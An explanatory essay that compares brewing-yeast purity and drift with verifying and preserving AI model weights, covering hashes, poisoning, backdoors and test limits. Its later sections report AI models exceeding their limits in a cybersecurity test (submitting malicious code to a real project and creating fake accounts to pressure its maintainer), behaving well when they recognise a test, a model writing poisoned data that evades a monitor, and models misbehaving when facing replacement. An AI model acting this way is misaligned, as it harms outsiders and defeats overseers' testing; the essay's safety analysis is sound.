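Most users still have to run the check themselves or trust the website to do it. In OpenSSF's podcast, Maruseac describes a possible future in which PyTorch and other software for running models would refuse to load a model if its signature fails the check. The pharmacy cannot run the check because the model's files stay on the developer's computers. It would have to rely on statistical tests of the model's answers or on evidence from the developer.

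### Six cases where the answers differ

The four kinds of sameness often occur together. For example, an untouched copy of a model, run in the same way under its original name, has all four. But a small technical change can remove some of them and leave the others.

| Change to the original model | Same name? | Same lineage? | Same behaviour? | Same exact content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in the weights | Yes | Yes | Depends on the bit | No |
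| Same weights, split into different files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights yes, files no |
| 4-bit version | Often, with a suffix | Yes | Only partly | No |
| Fine-tuning adapter merged in | Sometimes | Yes | No, by design | No |
| Second model trained to imitate the first | Usually not | Only through its training data | Perhaps, on familiar questions | No |
| Same weights, different prompt template | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Weights yes, files perhaps |

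The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the stored number. If a weight of 0.3172 is stored in a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.0002, which will rarely affect an answer. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 20,800, which could ruin the model's output. The hash changes completely in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which change occurred.

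Customers could not notice a change in how the weights are split into files. Hugging Face recommends files of about 20 gigabytes and, as of 2025, accepted none above 50. A developer could upload 140 gigabytes of weights as seven files or as three. The weights would be the same, but the files would have different hashes and would no longer match the original manifest.

Some harmless conversions even make a model safer. Certain older file formats can hide program code alongside the weights, and attackers have exploited this. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes a Hugging Face tool that automatically converts models saved with PyTorch to safetensors, a safer format. A company that bans the older formats may need this conversion, but the developer's signature will not match the converted file. Hugging Face or the company then has to sign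 that file, and users have to trust the new signature.

A 4-bit version of a model is made by rounding the original's weights, so some of its answers may differ. Rounding gives many different weights the same value, so nobody can reconstruct the original from the 4-bit file or prove from that file alone which model it came from. Someone who has the original can check by repeating the conversion with the same software and comparing the hashes of the two 4-bit files, provided the software always produces the same output from the same input.

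An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original ones alone. In a common design, merging it replaces a layer's weights *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, *B* and *A* together contain only 65,536. For any input *x*, *W*′*x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*), so the merged model behaves like the original with a separate adapter, apart from rounding. Merging nevertheless changes the weights file and therefore its hash. Keeping the adapter separate creates the opposite problem. The original files still pass the check although the adapter changes the answers, so the developer has to include the adapter in the signed manifest.

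Behavioural tests can fail to distinguish a model from another trained to imitate it. The imitator learns from the first model's answers and may inherit none of its weights. The two can agree on every question in a test and still differ on the next one, much as *S. pastorianus* II and III looked alike until Hansen grew them as films at cool temperatures. Comparing hashes of their weights tells them apart at once. Whether the imitator descends from the first model depends on how descent is defined. CoSAI treats imitation, which developers call distillation, as one way of deriving a new model from an old one, alongside fine-tuning and quantisation, and calls for a new signature in each case.

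The last case is the prompt template, the fixed text that software puts around each message to mark where the user's words end and the model's answer should begin. A different template gives the same weights a different input. Developers often store the template with the tokenizer files, in which case changing it invalidates the signature. But if the pharmacy's supplier runs software that uses its own template, every file can pass the check while the customer gets different answers.

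### Whether the second premise holds

The argument from precedent assumes that brewers could identify their strain by stable traits and so tell whether they still had it. Hansen's tests support this assumption within limits. A laboratory that followed his test conditions could distinguish a brewery's yeast from the species it knew, but it could not rule out differences that its tests didn't detect.

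If a weight file's hash matches that of the tested file, the developer has the tested weights, and the old test results still apply as long as the serving configuration is also the same. But the hash contains no information about what those results were, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice has as valid a hash as one that gives good advice.

A signature also does not show that the files were sound when someone signed them. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes AI software for analysing images. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release process, with valid signed statements about their origin.

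A mismatch between two hashes is also less informative than a difference between two yeasts. Hansen learned something about how two yeasts develop when he found that they formed spores at different times, but a developer whose hashes differ knows only that at least one bit has changed. If applied strictly, the check rejects a model that has been converted to a safer file format as well as one that has been sabotaged.

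Signed statements can fill part of this gap. CoSAI proposes that developers sign claims about a model's content, how they made it and how it scored on a test. OpenSSF is working on a format that would combine these claims in one file, where a developer could also state that one model is a quantised version of another. Such a signature would prove who made a claim and which model it concerned, but users would still have to decide whether to believe the claim.

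If a conversion should leave every weight unchanged, a developer can compare the weights number by number and then sign the new files. That does not work for a 4-bit version, because most of the numbers have changed. The developer instead has to test both versions under the same conditions, as Hansen did with yeasts, and include questions like the one about ibuprofen.

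## Testing for contamination and hidden defects

A developer can use a hash to confirm which weights a file contains, but not whether those weights are any good. Similarly, a brewery could pitch its usual yeast and still send out beer containing bacteria that were too few to see or taste but would sour it months later.

### Brown's forcing test

Brown, who worked at Worthington's brewery in Burton, learned long afterwards that *Saccharobacillus pastorianus*, a threadlike bacterium that produces lactic acid, had caused the souring in 1866. Burton's breweries brewed from October to May and almost shut down in summer, so they had to store very large stocks for the warm months. Export ales had to keep even longer. Spoiled beer sometimes cost the breweries a great deal of money, and only their high profit margins made the system workable.

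Brown thought an early warning would help even without a cure, because the brewery could sell the doubtful beer before it went bad. He first measured the nitrogen compounds left in the beer, which chemists at the time thought caused spoilage. The measurements were laborious and had no predictive value. He had just turned to the microscope when he came across Pasteur's book on wine in 1870. By 1871 he had compared the sediments of sound and faulty beers of various ages and worked out how the bacterium develops. It first gives beer a silky cloudiness and later slowly turns it acid. Brown blamed it for nine-tenths of the trouble with Burton's stored beers.

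For the forcing test that grew out of this work, Brown took about 100 cubic centimetres of beer that had just gone into cask, with its normal sediment still suspended. He kept the sample at 80 to 85 °F (27 to 29 °C) for about three weeks and then examined it under the microscope. All beer resists bacteria to some degree, so a few bacteria in fresh beer may never spoil it. By the end of the test, Brown could see whether the sample had contained enough bacteria to overcome that resistance. He had chosen these conditions by comparing many forced samples with beer that matured normally in cask.

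Forcing also solves a counting problem. Suppose one cell in 100,000 is foreign. If the foreign share is *p* and the brewer examines *n* cells, the chance of seeing at least one foreign cell is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1,000 cells, that comes to about 1%. For a 95% chance, the brewer would have to examine some 300,000 cells. In a closed flask, however, the yeast soon stops multiplying for lack of oxygen, while bacteria that need no oxygen carry on. Their share then roughly doubles each time they divide:

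| Doublings of the bacteria | Share of all cells | Chance of finding one among 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.13% | 72% |
| 10 | 1% | More than 99.9% |

Bacteria that divide only once every two days manage ten doublings in three weeks.

Keeping a flask of beer warm can reveal only the microbes that are in the flask. If a beer contains an average of one bacterium per litre, a sample of 100 cubic centimetres has only about a 10% chance of containing any, and the brewer would need 30 such samples for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Missing such a light infection probably mattered little to Brown, because it might never overcome the beer's resistance.

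Since every sample stood at the same high temperature, Brown could also find infections in winter, when only the cold weather kept the beer outside from spoiling.

### Why the flask missed wild yeast

The test worked for bacteria but not for wild yeast. Brown found no reliable match between how the "secondary" yeasts that appear in cask or bottle grew in a forcing flask and how they grew in a cask. In about 1877, he had watched single cells of these yeasts and found that they did not descend from the pitching yeast. Beer turned cloudy while they became established, and the usual clearing agents did not help. Brewers had once accepted this as a stage in making a mature beer, whose flavour partly depended on it. By 1916 the public wanted young, bright beer, and Brown thought these yeasts caused more trouble than bacteria did.

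His later experiments pointed to oxygen. Within limits, a yeast's capacity to multiply is proportional to the free oxygen it has absorbed. Beer picks up some air on its way into a new vessel, and the yeast cells in it, wild or not, quickly use up the oxygen. Growth soon stops in a sealed glass flask because no more air can enter, but air seeps through the wood of a cask, so the yeasts there can go on multiplying. Flask and cask are much the same for bacteria that grow without oxygen, because the yeast absorbs the oxygen so quickly in both.

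Brown tried to adapt the flask, but the procedure became too complicated for everyday use. Instead, he forced samples of each brew in small casks at 75 to 80 °F for 10 to 14 days and checked them daily for cloudiness. At the end he rolled the casks over, spun a sample in a centrifuge and compared the amounts of pitching yeast and wild yeast under the microscope. Cloudiness alone could mislead him because pitching yeast that revives in the cask also clouds the beer, then usually settles again.

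Brewers did test for contaminants, as the third premise of the argument from precedent states. But the best-known test, forcing, covered only bacteria and did not depend on pure cultures. Brown was using it by about 1876, seven years before Carlsberg's first pure brew. AI developers can learn more from his trouble with wild yeast, because a test predicts what will happen in use only if the fault responds the same way under test conditions as it does in use.

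### Tampering and inherent defects

A model can be contaminated in two ways, and each needs its own kind of check. Someone can tamper with the files after the developer signs them, or the weights can already have an inherent defect when the developer signs them.

A hash detects tampering better than any test a brewer had. A brewer looked at a thousand cells and inferred the condition of the rest, but a hash is computed from the whole file, so it detects a subtle change as easily as a crude one.

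The same check cannot detect an inherent defect, because the defect was already in the file when it was signed. An attacker who can influence the training data therefore has an advantage over one who can only alter the finished model.

A brewer can recognise a bacterium as a separate cell with its own shape. Training on a bad example, by contrast, slightly changes many of the weights the model uses for everything else, so a developer has no separate part to look for.

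### How defects get into the weights

Defects can arise without an attacker. Researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect, called emergent misalignment, under a variety of other conditions too. Fine-tuning the pharmacy's model on bad code could therefore worsen its answers on other subjects as well as its code.

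Attackers can also plant a defect. In data poisoning, they add examples to the training data so that the model behaves as they wish when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

Adding more clean training data may not make poisoned documents less harmful. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the same 250 poisoned documents compromised models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This makes contamination harder to detect by sampling than it is in a brewery. If 250 poisoned documents lie among 100 million, a random sample of 100,000 has only a 22% chance of including at least one, and the person checking the sample still has to recognise it.

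Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In one experiment, which used a harmless trait, they told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

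Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In the first 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the data doesn't show which one the German belongs to. Training mainly ties the German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the feature that distinguishes the two sets of lists. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect on its own.

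The team saw the same pattern with a harmful trait. They trained a model on examples of gaming the way its work was graded, all under one particular system prompt, and its rate of misaligned answers stayed at about 7%, close to the rate before training. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 16% under that system prompt and left it unchanged under a normal one. The increase is modest and the model small, but a developer who tested the suspect data alone would have passed it. Testing Hansen's two Carlsberg yeasts separately would also have missed the problem, because they caused trouble only when mixed.

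A model can pass traits to another model through unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it write number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences sometimes comes to favour cats too, even though a filter that searches the sequences for mentions of cats would find nothing.

According to earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, the trait passes only if both models start from the same initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through an adapter. Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for their language models. But clean data also strengthened the poison in a small image classifier, where they trained all the weights, and in an experiment where the model learned a 19th-century manner from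 outdated bird names. Their main finding therefore does not depend on subliminal learning.

Developers can screen training data before they use it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. The researchers instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also has other defences. Even so, a developer cannot assume that data is harmless because it passed a screen.

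### How much a clean test proves

Since neither a hash nor a data screen can rule out an inherent defect, the developer has to test how the model behaves. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 questions at random from those the pharmacy's customers ask, and the model answers all of them safely. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, set this chance to 5%:

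(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model that answers a million questions a day could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the developer would need three million clean trials and a reliable way to judge every answer.

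This bound applies to the average failure rate on the kind of questions in the test. Suppose a model has a backdoor that produces a dangerous answer whenever a question contains a certain phrase, and that one question in ten million contains it. A test of 3,000 questions has a 0.03% chance of including the phrase, so it will almost certainly miss the backdoor. The bound is still correct, because the average failure rate is far below 1 in 1,000, but someone who knows the phrase can cause the failure every time. The German-speaking model would likewise have passed any test that didn't mention Michael.

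The rare condition can also be ordinary. If the model gives bad advice about one seldom-used medicine, hardly any test questions will reveal it. If doctors then start prescribing that medicine widely, the mix of questions changes and the old bound no longer holds.

Developers therefore also stress-test their models by searching for questions likely to cause failures. If one ordinary question in 100,000 leads to a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If the tester finds a type of question that leads to one in 100 times, a test of 1,000 of those will almost certainly reveal it. These odds match the brewer's for 1,000 cells before and after forcing.

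Brown could use warmth to speed up the growth of the bacteria he was looking for, but no single condition brings out every defect in a model, so the tester has to guess where to look. A failure that appears only under extreme prompting may also never affect a customer, so test results need to be compared with ordinary use, as Brown compared his with ordinary casks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare behaviours in large-scale use from small tests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to larger numbers. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. At best, a developer could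 therefore use 1,000 test queries to forecast behaviour over a million. However, the test queries must resemble later ones, and a backdoor triggered by a single phrase would probably not show up in the trend.

### When the model recognises the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment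 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measures how often, in 100 simulated scenarios, each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It also examines the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task, to see why they did not try this in the other runs.

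| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
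| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Similarly, Brown's infected winter beer was sound until he warmed it, which exposed the infection. A tester could check for a hidden tendency to attack by removing the obstacles in the simulation.

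The newer Claude models may also have low rates because they recognise the test and behave well in response. Mythos 5's chain of thought mentioned a possible alignment test, one that checks whether a model respects its limits, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from recognising the test and how much from better alignment.

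A model may also attack more often when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than its rate on real systems. The team also ran every model without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so these figures are not the rates customers would see.

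Brown's flask tests gave misleading results because the flask lacked a condition that wild yeast met in the cask. He could identify that condition and reproduce it in small casks. In a model test, any detail that looks artificial may change the result, and testers may not know which details matter. The problem could also return with each new model. Successive models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, increasingly stated that their surroundings were simulated.

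Testing on real systems is the nearest equivalent to Brown's casks, but it can affect outsiders, whereas Brown risked only some beer if a small cask went bad. AISI's exercise in July was realistic enough to reach people who had never agreed to take part. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, and it ran the follow-up experiments in simulation, where a model is more likely to recognise a test.

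Testers also can't rely on asking the model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July exercise in simulation, after inserting into the model's summary of its earlier work as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

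The team recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model reasoned that nothing around it was real. In July, Mythos 5 reasoned this way about a real person. Good behaviour is harder to interpret because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

### Contaminants grow, inherent defects do not

Repeated testing helps a brewer more than a developer. Suppose one cell in a million in the pitching yeast is wild, and that in each batch the wild yeast doubles once more than the brewing yeast. After *b* batches, the ratio of wild to brewing yeast is

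2^*b* / 1,000,000

The wild yeast makes up 0.8% of the cells after 13 batches, passes 1% in the next, and reaches half after 20. A brewer who counts 1,000 cells from the first batch will almost certainly find no wild cells, but a brewer who counts 1,000 after the tenth batch has a 64% chance of finding at least one. At that point only one cell in 1,000 is wild, and the brewer can still discard the yeast and start again from clean stock.

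An inherent defect is in every copy of the weights from the first day, and copying the file does not make it more frequent. A second random test of the same size is therefore no more likely to find it than the first. The developer has to rely on the growing number of customer questions to expose it. If the failure rate is 1 in 10 million and the model answers a million questions a day, a failure will occur about once every ten days. Because all copies are identical, a customer who notices and reports a wrong answer can alert the developer to a problem in all of them. Restoring the stored file will not help, since it contains the same defect. The developer has to train new weights, go back to a model without the defect or add a filter that blocks the dangerous answers.

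## Storage and drift: why yeast changes and copied weights do not

The cells of a pure yeast culture change as they multiply, so a brewer who keeps out every wild yeast can still end up with a different yeast. Change of this kind, in something that keeps the same name, is called drift. Brewers deal with it by going back to a stored stock. Developers can go back to a stored copy of a model's weights far more precisely, but they need to do so less often because copying the file does not change it.

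### How many mutations one batch contains

A yeast cell copies its DNA before it divides and sometimes gets a letter wrong. Zhu, Siegal and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Precise estimates of mutation rate and spectrum in yeast* (2014). They grew 145 lines of a laboratory yeast for about 2,060 generations each. Every 20 generations or so, they restarted each line from the colony nearest a mark on the plate, so that fast-growing cells had no advantage. They sequenced the yeast and counted 867 single-letter changes, which gives a rate *μ* of 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter per generation. The genome has about 12 million letters and these cells carried two copies of it, so a new cell has roughly a 1 in 250 chance of a new single-letter change.

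A brewery grows enough cells for this to matter. A vessel of 1,000 hectolitres with ten million cells per millilitre holds *N* = 10¹⁵ of them. Each letter can change into three others, so in the last doubling alone, the average number of cells that acquire one particular change is

*N* · *μ* / 3 = 10¹⁵ × 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 3 ≈ 56,000

Some changes are less common than others, but even one a thousand times rarer than average occurs in about 56 cells. So nearly every possible single-letter change arises in every batch.

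Most of them never affect the beer, because 56,000 cells in 10¹⁵ is only one in 18 billion. For drinkers to notice, the changed cells have to outgrow the rest. If they multiply faster by a fraction *s* per generation, the ratio *r* of changed to unchanged cells after *g* generations is

*r*(*g*) = *r*(0) · (1 + *s*)^*g*

With three generations per batch and an advantage of 5.7% (an estimate from a working brewery), the changed cells would need about 140 batches to make up half the yeast.

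Larger genetic changes can spread sooner because they arise more often. In Zhu and colleagues' yeast lines, a cell gained an extra chromosome about once in 10,000 divisions. Yeast has 16 chromosomes, so gaining a particular one is still about 100,000 times as common as a particular single-letter change. With the same advantage, cells with the extra chromosome would make up half the yeast after about 70 batches.

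### What changed in four breweries

Yeast in some real breweries has changed faster than that. In *From lab to lager*, Large (2021) sequenced ale yeast from four breweries in the United States and Canada that had repitched it between 14 and 36 times. At Postdoc Brewing in Washington State, the yeast arrived with three copies of chromosome V, and after 26 repitchings almost half the cells had four. In a second run there, more than a quarter of the cells had the fourth copy on arrival, and nearly all had it by the 29th repitching.

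This change may have been a repair. Most chromosomes in this yeast come in four copies, and Large infers that an ancestor had four copies of chromosome V too. Suppliers often build up a stock from very few cells, sometimes one, so any flaw in those cells passes into all the yeast they sell. Hansen's method has the same weakness, because the brewer gets a uniform yeast with whatever mutations the chosen cell had.

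Another change affected clumping, which brewers call flocculation. Towards the end of fermentation, the cells of many brewing yeasts stick together and sink, which clears the beer and makes the yeast easier to collect. Some cells had replaced the end of one copy of chromosome VIII with the end of another, gaining an extra copy of a clumping gene. This change arose independently many times, and by the 26th repitching at Postdoc, 44% of the yeast had it.

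In laboratory tests, the changed cells settled faster than the original yeast but grew no faster in wort. Their advantage, which Large estimates at 5.7% per generation, may therefore come from how brewers harvest the yeast. Many ale brewers used to skim it from the top of the vessel. Over the last half century, many breweries have switched to vessels with a conical bottom and draw off the yeast that has sunk, so clumping cells now have a better chance of getting into the next batch. *Moderate expression and activity of flocculins underlie the characteristic flocculation phenotype* makes a similar argument for lager yeast.

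Yeast can also lose the ability to clump. Large cites a study at Sapporo's breweries in Japan, in which three isolates of a lager yeast clumped less after three years of repitching. Each isolate had a different fault involving the same gene. Harvesting from the bottom favours cells that clump, so it cannot explain this loss, though a brewery that collects yeast with a centrifuge would at least not favour those cells.

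Drinkers may be able to taste some of these changes. Large's study compared beer brewed with the original yeast to beer brewed with two clones from the 26th repitching. The clone with the altered chromosome VIII left more sugar in the beer and, in one trial, more than twice as much diacetyl, which tastes buttery. Tasters at a homebrewing convention noticed a difference in sweetness and maltiness. But the clone may also have had other mutations, so it is unclear which one changed the beer.

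Part of the drift happens before the yeast reaches the brewery. Pitching 20 hectolitres takes about 2.4 × 10¹³ cells, and growing that many from one cell takes at least 44 doublings. The 26 repitchings at Postdoc added only about 78 more. If the cells with the altered chromosome VIII had the same advantage throughout, they would already have made up about 1% of the yeast at the first pitching, which helps explain how they could spread so far in 26 batches. Large, Hanson and colleagues (2020) concluded in an earlier report on the brewery samples, *Genomic stability and adaptation of beer brewing yeasts during serial repitching*, that ale yeast is still being domesticated.

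### Why the beer may stay the same

Other researchers have found brewery yeast to be stable. Powell and Diacetis (2007) detected no genetic change in two brewery strains, but whole-genome sequencing was not yet routine, and the usual DNA tests could have missed some changes. In *Genetic drift and variation in brewing yeast cultures*, Powell and Nguyen (2012) described declining yeast quality as a frequent result of repitching.

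*Amino Acid Utilization During Twelve Consecutive Industrial Repitching Cycles of Saccharomyces pastorianus* (Obrovnik, Ocvirk and colleagues, 2026) followed a lager yeast through 12 fermentations of 3,250 hectolitres each. The alcohol content stayed close to 5.07%, and more than 95% of the cells were alive throughout. But the number of cells at the end of fermentation fell from 13.4 million per millilitre in the first batch to 4.4 million in the last. Earlier settling is one possible explanation. The team reported no genetic tests, and with a single series of batches it could not separate the effect of reusing the yeast from other changes in the brewery over the same period.

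Laboratory experiments can run for longer. In *Laboratory Evolution of a Saccharomyces cerevisiae × S. eubayanus Hybrid* (2019), Gorter de Vries, Voskamp and colleagues fermented wort with a newly made lager hybrid in six small vessels, leaving 7% of the liquid in each to start the next batch. After 52 to 468 generations, they isolated 55 single cells, grew each into a culture and found 76 single-letter DNA changes and 43 small insertions or deletions. Zhu and colleagues' mutation rate predicts about 50 single-letter changes for that much growth, so the hybrid does not seem to have mutated unusually fast.

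Fifteen of the 55 isolates had lost respiration, the ability to use oxygen to get energy from food. Yeast can make beer without respiring, because the oxygen in wort soon runs out, but cells that cannot respire tend to ferment more slowly and can cause off-flavours. In full-strength wort at 12 °C, the conditions closest to those in a lager brewery, four of ten isolates had lost respiration after only 13 to 16 batches. Six isolates, all from vessels at 30 °C, could no longer use maltotriose, one of the main sugars in wort. Yeast in two of the six vessels had begun to clump, which the original hybrid did not do. A strain that has spent a century in breweries may be more stable than this new hybrid.

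These findings are compatible because many mutations have no effect on the beer, and a harmful one hardly matters while only one cell in a hundred has it. Whether a brewer notices a change depends on which mutations spread and how long the yeast stays in use.

### From sugar flasks to liquid nitrogen

Brewers limit drift by regularly discarding their yeast and restarting from stock. According to Large, they often stop after about eight repitchings. That is about 24 generations, during which cells with a 5.7% advantage increase less than fourfold relative to the others. If a brewery pitched a new batch every two weeks and never restarted, its yeast would go through about 780 generations in ten years. If it restarted after every eighth repitching, its yeast would never be more than about 75 generations from the stock, including the 50 or so doublings needed to fill a 1,000-hectolitre vessel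 from one cell.

For this to work, the stock itself must hardly change. Hansen kept his in flasks of cane-sugar solution, where the yeast stayed alive for years but had too few other nutrients to divide much, so it made fewer errors in copying its DNA. Suppliers now commonly freeze their stocks at −80 °C in glycerol, which protects the cells from ice.

NCYC, Britain's National Collection of Yeast Cultures in Norwich, keeps yeast in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where the cells do not grow. Breweries can deposit their own strains there confidentially. The collection stores each strain by two methods, keeps a backup at another site and tests for contamination before and after storage.

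Frozen yeast sometimes fails to regrow. Zhu and colleagues could not revive seven of the 152 lines they had started from frozen stocks, although mutations accumulated over about 2,000 generations had probably weakened those seven. Storage can also change the balance of a mixture, as Pasteur found when a different yeast grew from his dried sample.

The London brewery Truman's deposited six yeast cultures with NCYC in 1958 and got its yeast back more than fifty years later. The Drinks Business reports that two beer enthusiasts restarted the company in 2010, and *The Return of Truman's Yeast* (The Gentle Author, 2013) describes a visit to the collection with its general manager. Four of the cultures sink to the bottom, and Truman's chose the two that rise to the top. These two fermented normally in trial brews, and the manager said the yeast had exceeded expectations. The revival shows that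 the yeast survived, but it is harder to know whether it makes the same beer as in the 1950s, because nobody could taste the old beer fresh beside the new.

### Why the thousandth copy matches the first

Computers make copying errors too, but software can detect and correct them. The 140 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example contain about 1.1 × 10¹² bits. If a storage system gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, one copy has about a 0.1% chance of containing an error. Over a chain of a thousand copies, each made from the last, the chance of at least one error rises to about 67%. If the software checks the hash after every copy, it can discard a faulty one and copy the intact file again, so the thousandth copy has the same bits as the first.

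A brewer cannot check yeast this way, because sequencing a cell destroys it and the vessel holds 10¹⁵ cells. A mutation can also spread through the culture by giving a yeast cell more descendants, whereas a flipped bit does not cause a file to be copied more often.

A stored file can still decay or disappear. The hash reveals damage only when someone recalculates it, so the developer has to check the copies regularly to catch damage while at least one is still good. If each of three sites has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. But failures are often linked. For example, one company may run all three sites with the same faulty software, or encrypt every copy with a key that it later loses.

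### What to store besides the weights

A later user needs the surrounding software to run the weights, and also needs a way to check whether the revived model works as it used to.

| What to store | Why a later user needs it |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer and configuration files | To turn text into the right numbers and put the weights in the right layers |
| The code that ran the model, including the other software it relied on | Newer software may not read the old files or may calculate differently |
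| Settings, prompt template, system prompts and filters | To reproduce the conditions in which customers got their answers |
| Test questions and the original results | To check that the revived model behaves as before |
| Suitable hardware, or software that imitates it | The old code may not run on later chips |

Even when the old code runs, a different chip may produce slightly different results, because computers round as they calculate and chips may add numbers in a different order. If a computer that keeps four significant digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8 and then 1,001. In a model, such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which fragment of text the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The developer should therefore store the probabilities the model calculated for some fixed questions,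 and allow a small margin when comparing them with the revived model's.

Storing the training data and code is no substitute for storing the weights. Training usually begins from random numbers, so a second run with the same data ends with different weights unless the developer reproduces every random choice and calculation. Truman's general manager made a similar point about brewing when he told The Gentle Author that "anyone can follow a recipe" but that the yeast makes the beer great.

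The developer's archive may also not include everything that shaped an answer. If a customer complains in 2031 about ibuprofen advice that a pharmacy's AI model gave in 2026, the pharmacy can recreate the conditions only if it kept the system prompt it used at the time. Even then, the pharmacy can use the revived model to find only how likely the answer was, because the software picks each fragment of text at random according to the model's probabilities. The pharmacy needs a record of the conversation to know what the customer read.

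### What developers promise to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses significantly internally from then on. Anthropic wants to be able to offer old models again, since some users value them and researchers can still learn from them. It also mentions possible risks to the models' welfare, and fictional test scenarios in which some Claude models behaved badly when facing replacement.

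Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost step. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, one 140-gigabyte copy costs less than three dollars a month. Keeping a model available to customers is much more expensive, because computers have to keep the weights in working memory, ready for requests. According to Anthropic, the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer, which is why it still retires old ones.

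The commitment covers the weights and a report on each retired model, including an interview with it. It does not mention the software and hardware needed to run the model, though Anthropic could not bring a model back without them.

Anthropic's commitment also guarantees nothing after the company closes. Truman's could recover its yeast because an outside collection had kept it while the brewery was out of business. An independent archive could do the same for weights, but the commitment does not provide for one.

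Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and on request to customers who build their own products. Anthropic chose it for continued access partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and did not promise the same for every model. A pharmacy that relies on another Claude model may therefore lose access to it even though Anthropic still has the weights.

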